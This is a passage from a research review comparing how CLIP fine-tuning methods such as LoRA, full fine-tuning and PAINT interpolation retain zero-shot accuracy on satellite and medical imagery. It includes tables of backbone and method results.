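The study trained every CLIP method at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which is moderate for full fine-tuning and low for LoRA. LoRA still reached the highest target score, but a higher rate might have reduced its ImageNet accuracy more. Full fine-tuning might have kept more of its ImageNet accuracy at a lower rate. The study also tested only one LoRA rank and reports a single score per method, without repeated seeds. LoRA's 0.8-point lead over full fine-tuning on the target could therefore be due to chance, though the 67-point gap on ImageNet is unlikely to be.

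Averaging adds another uncertainty, because each round combines eight models that have drifted apart. This could cancel some harmful changes or produce a model that works well for none of the participants. Without a run on the pooled images, it is impossible to tell which effect dominated.

The earlier experiments by Zavras and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the later study, partly test whether federated averaging caused the loss. They fine-tuned only the image encoder on BigEarthNet images, without federated learning, for one epoch at the same peak learning rate. ViT-L/14 ended at 66.2% on ImageNet, close to the 63.1% of the image-only federated run, which trained for longer. Federated averaging therefore probably did not cause most of the loss in that run. This comparison does not cover the runs that trained both encoders.

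### Why interpolation worked less well after long training

Lösche and colleagues also tried PAINT, which mixes the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones. They applied it to full fine-tuning and looked for the mixture that did best on BigEarthNet while lowering ImageNet accuracy by at most 1%. After training to convergence, even a small share of the fine-tuned weights lowered it by more than that. Checkpoints from shorter training gave a better compromise between the two datasets, though with lower BigEarthNet scores. Some mixtures still beat the fully fine-tuned model on both datasets after long training.

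Lösche and colleagues attribute the weaker result to training both encoders and training for longer, which the original PAINT experiments did not do. The second-order estimate of forgetting assumes that the drop in ImageNet accuracy grows with the square of the mixing weight α. If the drop is 67.8 points at α = 1, it passes one point at α ≈ 0.12, where, by the same rough argument, the model has gained only about 23% of the improvement on the target. A model that lost nine points in fine-tuning can go to α ≈ 0.33 before the drop passes one point, and gains about 55%.

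Zavras and colleagues started from a nine-point loss with ViT-L/14, and their results are somewhat better than this estimate. They applied PAINT to four CLIP backbones with the same recipe, so their study is also the most direct comparison of backbones on zero-shot accuracy.

| Backbone | ImageNet: before | ImageNet: halfway | ImageNet: fine-tuned | EuroSAT: before | EuroSAT: halfway | EuroSAT: fine-tuned |
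|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63.3% | 59.6% | 50.5% | 44.5% | 58.4% | 17.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.4% | 63.8% | 16.9% | 53.8% | 45.1% | 40.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.5% | 74.2% | 66.2% | 63.7% | 72.3% | 64.2% |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images | 76.5% | 75.3% | 66.5% | 62.9% | 68.2% | 54.8% |

Before interpolation, ViT-B/16 kept 25% of its ImageNet accuracy and ViT-B/32 kept 80%, although the two differ only in patch size. The larger models kept 87% or 88%, and Zavras and colleagues cite earlier research that also found larger models less prone to forgetting. Each figure appears to come from one run, so the large drop for ViT-B/16 needs to be replicated before it can be attributed to the smaller patches.

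The EuroSAT columns help explain why results on a closely related benchmark are hard to interpret. For three of the four backbones, EuroSAT accuracy rose up to the halfway model and then fell. Moderate satellite training helps with other satellite images, but more makes the model too specific to BigEarthNet's labels. A drop on EuroSAT can therefore mean that a method went past the useful amount of training, while a drop on ImageNet is simply lost accuracy. ViT-B/32 lost more than half its EuroSAT accuracy and a fifth of its ImageNet accuracy, whereas ViT-B/16 lost more on ImageNet than on EuroSAT. Which benchmark suffers more can therefore depend on the backbone, even when the method stays the same.

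However, the halfway models scored lower than the fully fine-tuned ones on the target, BigEarthNet. With ViT-L/14, mAP was 65.9 at the halfway point and 81.5 after full fine-tuning. The gains from mixtures with less of the fine-tuned weights are hard to judge, because all four pretrained backbones score exactly 15.18. Different models are very unlikely to agree to the second decimal unless the scoring gave every image the same value, in which case the target curve is of little use for judging mixtures close to pretrained CLIP.

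### Medical images

Medical comparisons usually start from BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-type model trained on 15 million figures and captions from biomedical articles. In *ACE-LoRA*, Aydın, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) adapted it to chest X-rays and their written reports, using the same contrastive loss for every method. They then tested zero-shot accuracy on X-ray datasets not used in training. CheXpert 5×200 has five diagnoses, RSNA has images with and without pneumonia, and SIIM has images with and without a collapsed lung.

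| Method | CheXpert 5×200 | RSNA | SIIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, not adapted | 35.5% | 74.3% | 61.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 47.4% | 73.9% | 70.5% |
| LoRA | 45.8% | 72.9% | 72.5% |
| CoOp | 40.9% | 75.1% | 65.7% |

Full fine-tuning and LoRA were within two points of each other on every dataset, and both gained far more than they lost. These tests resemble a distribution shift more than an outside benchmark, because the training reports describe the same conditions. For BiomedCLIP, the relevant loss would be in accuracy on other kinds of medical image, such as tissue slides, but Aydın and colleagues trained a separate model for those and did not test the X-ray models on them.

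*Sparse Spectral LoRA* (Nejati Manzari, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues, 2026) compared BiomedCLIP models on nine radiology benchmarks covering X-ray, ultrasound, MRI and CT. Full fine-tuning averaged 56.8%, and LoRA averaged 50.7% at rank 8, 54.7% at rank 16 and 55.5% at rank 32. The table has no score for BiomedCLIP before adaptation, so it does not measure retention.

Neither medical study tested its models on ordinary photographs, which hospitals have little reason to do. In *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026) single out a different gap, which is that researchers rarely test such models on images from another institution.

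Nejati Manzari and colleagues measured forgetting in a chatbot that accepts images by training it on questions about eye scans and then on questions about pathology slides. With ordinary LoRA, the model lost more than half of its accuracy on the eye scans after 15 epochs of pathology training. Their method, which divides the correction among several small LoRA modules and picks the most relevant ones for each input, lost about 5%. The experiment did not include full fine-tuning, and it measured the loss of a skill learned in the first round of fine-tuning rather than in pretraining. Still, it is a second case, after EuroSAT, in which LoRA's low rank did not prevent a large loss.

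### Training CLIP to avoid unsafe content

Researchers do check general ability in one specialised use, safety training. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025) covers methods that retrain CLIP to steer away from sexual or violent material, and it reports zero-shot accuracy on 11 general datasets. An earlier method, Safe-CLIP, lost a significant part of that accuracy. SafeR-CLIP, which introduces harder examples gradually, came much closer to a CLIP model fine-tuned only on the safe image-caption pairs. Its weights also ended closer to the pretrained ones, which the paper suggests is a key reason for the smaller loss. The paper compares training objectives, so it does not show whether LoRA would have done better than either method.
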